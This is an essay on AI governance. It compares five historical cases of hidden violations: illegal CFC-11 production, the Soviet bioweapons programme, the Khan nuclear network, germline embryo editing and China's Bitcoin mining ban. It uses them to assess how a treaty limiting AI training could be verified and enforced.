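The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. A few companies made them, and the American firm DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's total. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included all the major producers. By 2009 every country had joined.

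The economist Scott Barrett has studied why this treaty worked when others failed. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a treaty has to attract members, get them to comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Negotiators can easily achieve any two of these by giving up the third. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required little of most countries, and Canada, which had promised a real cut, was about 30% over its target in 2005.

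Kyoto's penalty shows how enforcement can fail. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could cancel the penalty by insisting on a generous one. It could also ignore the penalty, since no other country was required to punish it.

The Montreal Protocol instead threatened to ban trade with countries that stayed out, both in the chemicals and in products containing them. Barrett reports that members never had to carry out the threat. It was credible because they would have gained by doing so, whereas sanctions often hurt the countries that impose them. When only some countries restrict an industry, production tends to move to the others, and a trade ban stops this leakage.

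Richer members had also paid poorer countries $2.27 billion by July 2007 to cover the costs of switching to other chemicals. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, both incentives helped persuade India, which had planned to expand its CFC production. It joined in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and members offered to help pay for the change.

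Barrett's earlier *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) develops a general theory of such self-enforcing agreements, in which each member does better by complying than by leaving or cheating. It supports Olson's view that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but finds that what counts as small depends on the problem, since three countries are too many for some problems and 200 are few enough for others. An AI agreement with many parties could therefore still work in principle, if its terms make staying out unattractive.

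The MIRI draft's ban on selling chips to outsiders resembles Montreal's trade ban because it would stop developers from moving to a country without limits. But the ozone negotiators were unusually lucky, because the damage from ozone loss was large, the cost of replacing CFCs was modest, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. A company that gives up training frontier models has no equally profitable substitute to sell.

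In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett also discusses leaders who offered to cut emissions if others did, including Margaret Thatcher in 1990 and Japan's Yukio Hatoyama in 2009. He takes such offers as a sign that countries would gain from acting together, but notes that they changed little because nothing enforced the resulting bargain. Anthropic's conditional offer to pause has the same weakness.

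### A banned gas from an unknown source

The treaty's most serious known violation came from unidentified factories. The treaty required every country to stop making CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to expand insulating foam, by 2010. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking the gas, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster as those stocks ran down. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the fall had slowed. The concentration at remote measuring stations dropped by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

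Scientists can work out emissions from such figures because CFC-11 breaks down in the upper atmosphere at a roughly known rate. If its average lifetime is 57.5 years and the air contains about 250 parts per trillion, about 4.3 parts per trillion disappear each year. The concentration fell by only 2.1 a year, so new emissions must have replaced the other 2.2, or about 54,000 tonnes a year. The researchers' fuller model gives the same figure for 2002 to 2012. For 2014 to 2016 it gives 67,000 tonnes a year, which is 13,000 more, give or take 5,000.

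The slowdown could have happened without any violation if changes in the winds had carried less CFC-11 to the heights where it breaks down. Montzka and colleagues simulated the atmosphere using weather records and found that such changes could explain at most half of the apparent increase in emissions.

Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, as it would if someone in the north were releasing more gas. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall together with those of industrial pollutants that come largely from eastern Asia, and models traced the air back to the same region.

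Leaks from old foam were an unlikely source, because the rate of leakage would have had to double in 15 years. The researchers concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it. They published this in May 2018, after about five years of high emissions, but could not name a factory or a country.

Campaigners made progress by talking to the people who used the gas. *Blowing It* (2018), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were making foam with CFC-11. Executives described this as common in the industry, and the agency calculated that use on this scale could account for most of the extra emissions.

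Chinese officials found much less. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* quotes a Chinese embassy letter reporting that checks on 19 foam companies had detected the gas at one and cleared 12, while six were still under investigation. Hou (2019), in *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*, reported that in May 2019 a body under China's environment ministry said inspectors had found no large-scale use and that significant consumption was "impossible".

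That same month, Rigby, Park and colleagues published stronger evidence in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used readings from stations on the islands of Jeju, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan, which are close enough to the mainland to catch plumes of polluted air. They then used models of how air moves to work out which pattern of emissions best explained the readings. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

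This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. In 2021 scientists still did not know where the rest had come from, partly because much of the world has no monitoring station near enough for them to trace it.

China found some of the factories. Its own account, in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), describes one behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning province, with 145 tonnes of raw material and no production records, and two in idle industrial buildings in Henan. Inspectors visited 1,172 businesses in late 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan. The production China uncovered was small compared with the rise in emissions, so most of the people responsible probably escaped punishment.

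The government had better control over the raw material. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, which 16 known Chinese plants produced as a by-product. From June 2019 officials supervised all 16 in person, and the plants had to install meters that reported their output. Ten chemical companies also set up a hotline and offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for information. Controlling the supply could stop a hidden factory without anyone having to find it, and a register of AI chips relies on the same reasoning.

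Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline, with a wide margin of error. Enforcement was probably the main cause. But emissions of two related gases from eastern China had started to fall one or two years earlier than CFC-11 emissions, so some producers may have stopped before anyone publicly accused them.

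The parties could largely contain this breach after six years. Foam made with the illegal gas will leak for decades, but this should not delay the ozone layer's recovery much if production stays low. An illegal AI model would be harder to contain, since people could copy it. Its training would also be harder to notice, because it gives off nothing that a station in another country can measure.

### A treaty partner that cheated for years

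The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Only a handful of states had ever run large programmes, and the United States had renounced its own in 1969. The convention has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents, but it greatly expanded its weapons programme around the time it joined. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

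In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government publicly raised its suspicions the next year, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and no outsider could investigate freely.

The best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American leaders then privately pressured Mikhail Gorbachev, and in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violations. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson published a map of where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

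This history suggests the earlier estimate of how often insiders report violations is too high for a closed society. If each of a programme's 30,000 staff had a 0.5% chance of coming forward each year, about 150 would do so annually. The Soviet programme ran for about 15 years before a senior scientist defected with a detailed account. Fear, loyalty and travel restrictions kept almost everyone silent, and many staff knew only about their own part of the work.

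The violator never faced a formal penalty. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on mutual visits in 1992, but these stopped within a few years. Some Russian military laboratories have never admitted foreign inspectors. Negotiators spent years drafting verification rules for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

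Later that year an unknown attacker posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI used genetic analysis to help link the spores to a flask at an American army laboratory, and concluded in 2008 that a scientist there, Bruce Ivins, had acted alone. He died before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 the National Research Council reviewed the evidence and found that the genetic analysis alone could not prove where the spores came from. As with the leaked language model miqu, investigators had more success tracing ancestry than proving who was responsible.

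A large training run should be easier to verify than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine plant and doesn't need much electricity. But AI is harder to give up, because governments and companies expect a great deal from it. Many generals doubted that biological weapons were useful, so most states lost little by giving them up. A state can destroy its stock of anthrax, but nobody could recall a contagious disease once it had spread.

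### Private suppliers of nuclear technology

Perhaps a dozen countries could enrich uranium when the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan began selling enrichment technology. In the early 1970s he had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of who supplied the parts. After building Pakistan's enrichment programme, he sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

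These three customers had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan had never joined, and the private engineers and traders who worked with Khan had made no such promise. They divided the work among firms in more than a dozen countries. A Malaysian manufacturer made centrifuge parts and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. A trader in Dubai handled orders. An inspector at any one of these firms might have seen only ordinary precision engineering.

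The network's secrecy ended in October 2003, when American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, which was carrying Malaysian centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes, and it handed over documents that included a bomb design. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. Courts in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa convicted several of his associates, mostly with light or suspended sentences. The episode led the Security Council to adopt Resolution 1540.

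Khan himself had been a suspect for almost 30 years. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. The United States also needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Governments knew who Khan was but were slow to act because they had other priorities.

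The sales were hard to reverse. Libya let the United States remove its equipment, but Iran and North Korea kept theirs. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. Investigators also found weapon designs on computers belonging to members of the network in Switzerland, and nobody could be sure how many copies existed.

Those files resemble the stolen weights of an AI model, but a country with a bomb design still needs enriched uranium and years of industrial work. Stolen weights are already the finished product, and the thief needs only enough chips to run them.

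### A professional norm and one scientist who broke it

Scientists call editing an embryo's DNA germline editing because the resulting person can pass the change on to children. CRISPR, a technique researchers developed in 2012, made it cheap. Within a few years, thousands of laboratories could edit human cells, and fertility clinics around the world could implant embryos.

No treaty dealt specifically with creating a pregnancy from a gene-edited embryo. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that doing so would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines prohibited it but carried no clear criminal penalty. Individual scientists had made no binding promise to refrain.

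He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited embryos to disable a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells. In November 2018 a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found his trial in a public Chinese registry. He Jiankui then announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born to another couple in 2019. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and at least one knew about the first pregnancy, but none made this public.

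Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and his university dismissed him. A Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China later amended its criminal code to cover implanting edited embryos.

The norm has since held fairly well. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian geneticist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos and implant them, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that none explicitly permitted it. No further births are publicly known. The norm may soon face a harder test, because American start-ups announced in 2025 that they would research embryo editing commercially.

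The restraint shown by so many capable laboratories is evidence against the claim that only a few actors can keep to a limit. But most of these laboratories gave up very little. Parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can usually have a clinic test several embryos and choose a healthy one, so there was little demand for editing. A norm against training powerful AI would require developers to give up large profits.

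The case is also weak evidence about secret violators, because He Jiankui wanted recognition and had registered his trial. Nobody can undo the edits in the three children, who could pass them on. Still, the consequences have stayed within their families, and his work gave other laboratories little they didn't already have, whereas a leaked AI model could spread to thousands of users in a day.

### Miners who hid from a ban

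Of the five cases, China's ban on Bitcoin mining had the most dispersed violators. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to the currency's ledger in return for new coins. In May 2021 the State Council announced a crackdown, and the provinces began to close mines. Sichuan ordered electricity companies to cut off 26 suspected projects within days. The miners had not agreed to stop, so the ban depended entirely on officials finding mines and shutting them down.

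The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of mining from the internet addresses of miners in certain pools, which are groups that share their earnings.

| Month | China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

Nobody could have built a fifth of the world's mining capacity between August and September. The Cambridge researchers concluded that many miners had probably stayed in China, routed their traffic through other countries, and then hidden it less carefully as they grew more confident. An inspector who relied on these figures in August 2021 would have thought the ban had completely succeeded.

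The ban had a large effect at first. The network's total computing power, which miners can't disguise by changing their internet addresses, fell by roughly half between May and early July. It recovered by the end of the year, as miners shipped their machines to countries such as the United States and Kazakhstan. This was leakage in Barrett's sense, because China had acted alone and other countries welcomed the business.

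Mining in China later grew again. Hashrate Index, which tracks the industry, put the country's share at about 14% in October 2025, the third largest in the world, and another firm, CryptoQuant, estimated 15% to 20%. The network by then had more than six times the computing power it had in April 2021, so even a 14% share was about twice as much computing as China had contributed before the ban, although newer machines use less electricity for each calculation.

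A powerful state with wide control over its electricity supply thus failed to eliminate small, profitable computing sites on its own territory. This may be partly because local officials had little interest in finding them once the large mines had gone, especially where there was spare electricity to sell. If a limit on AI is low enough that someone could break it with a few dozen chips, this is the most worrying of the five cases.

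The mining case is weaker evidence about large training runs, which are much harder to split into independent pieces. A miner can run ten machines in a shed and lose nothing by being cut off from other miners for a while. Switching off an illegal mine also ends the harm it does, so China could miss some mines without lasting damage, whereas an AI agreement might fail if even one violation went undetected.

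### What the violators had in common with AI developers

The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Capable actors | Who promised | How violations came to light | What followed | Could anyone undo the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | A few large producers, later joined by hidden factories | States | Air measurements, then interviews with users | China closed some factories and supervised the raw material | Mostly |
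| Biological Weapons Convention | A handful of states with large programmes | States | An accident and a defector | Russia admitted the violations but paid no formal penalty | Stocks, yes; an epidemic, no |
| Khan network | About a dozen states able to enrich uranium, plus private suppliers | The customer states, but not Pakistan or the suppliers | Intelligence work and a diverted ship | Khan received a pardon and some associates went to court | Only in Libya |
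| Germline editing | Thousands of laboratories and clinics | Nobody formally | A journalist, then the scientist himself | He went to prison and China tightened its law | No, but it affected only three children |
| Bitcoin mining | An unknown number of miners | Nobody | Internet addresses and electricity use | Miners moved abroad or hid, and many resumed | Yes |

Knowing who the actors were did little to prevent cheating. The Soviet Union attended the convention's meetings while violating it, and Western governments knew about Khan for decades. The owners of the CFC-11 factories were mostly unknown, but their emissions still fell.

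A party's ability to bind itself and those on its territory mattered more. Within a three-year period, China's government took on both hidden CFC-11 producers and hidden Bitcoin miners, and it had much more lasting success with the producers. They needed a steady supply of a chemical that came from 16 plants, and their customers could switch to legal alternatives. The miners already owned their machines and needed only electricity. AI developers are like the CFC-11 producers while they still have to buy new chips, but like the miners once they have enough.

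The cases also differ in whether anyone could *locate* the violator. Officials could find large Bitcoin mines, as they could find large data centres, but small mines survived. With CFC-11, scientists narrowed the source to a region without finding most of the factories. That was enough because the government that controlled the region had signed the treaty.

For the same reason, investigators did not have to trace each violation to an individual. Tracing the CFC-11 violations to China was enough, because China had little to gain from the illegal trade and a reputation to protect. Tracing violations to the Soviet Union achieved less, because the state had ordered them itself. When no state was responsible for the violator, as with the anthrax letters, investigators took years to reach a conclusion, and it was never tested in court.

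In every case the restraint, or at least the world, survived years of violations. CFC-11 emissions stayed high for about five years before anyone published the fact, and the Soviet programme continued through several American presidencies. The others could later reduce or live with any lead a violator gained. Governments could make similar mistakes with an AI limit and recover if they had several years to respond to a violation, but none of these restraints worked fast enough to serve as a model if they had only a few months.
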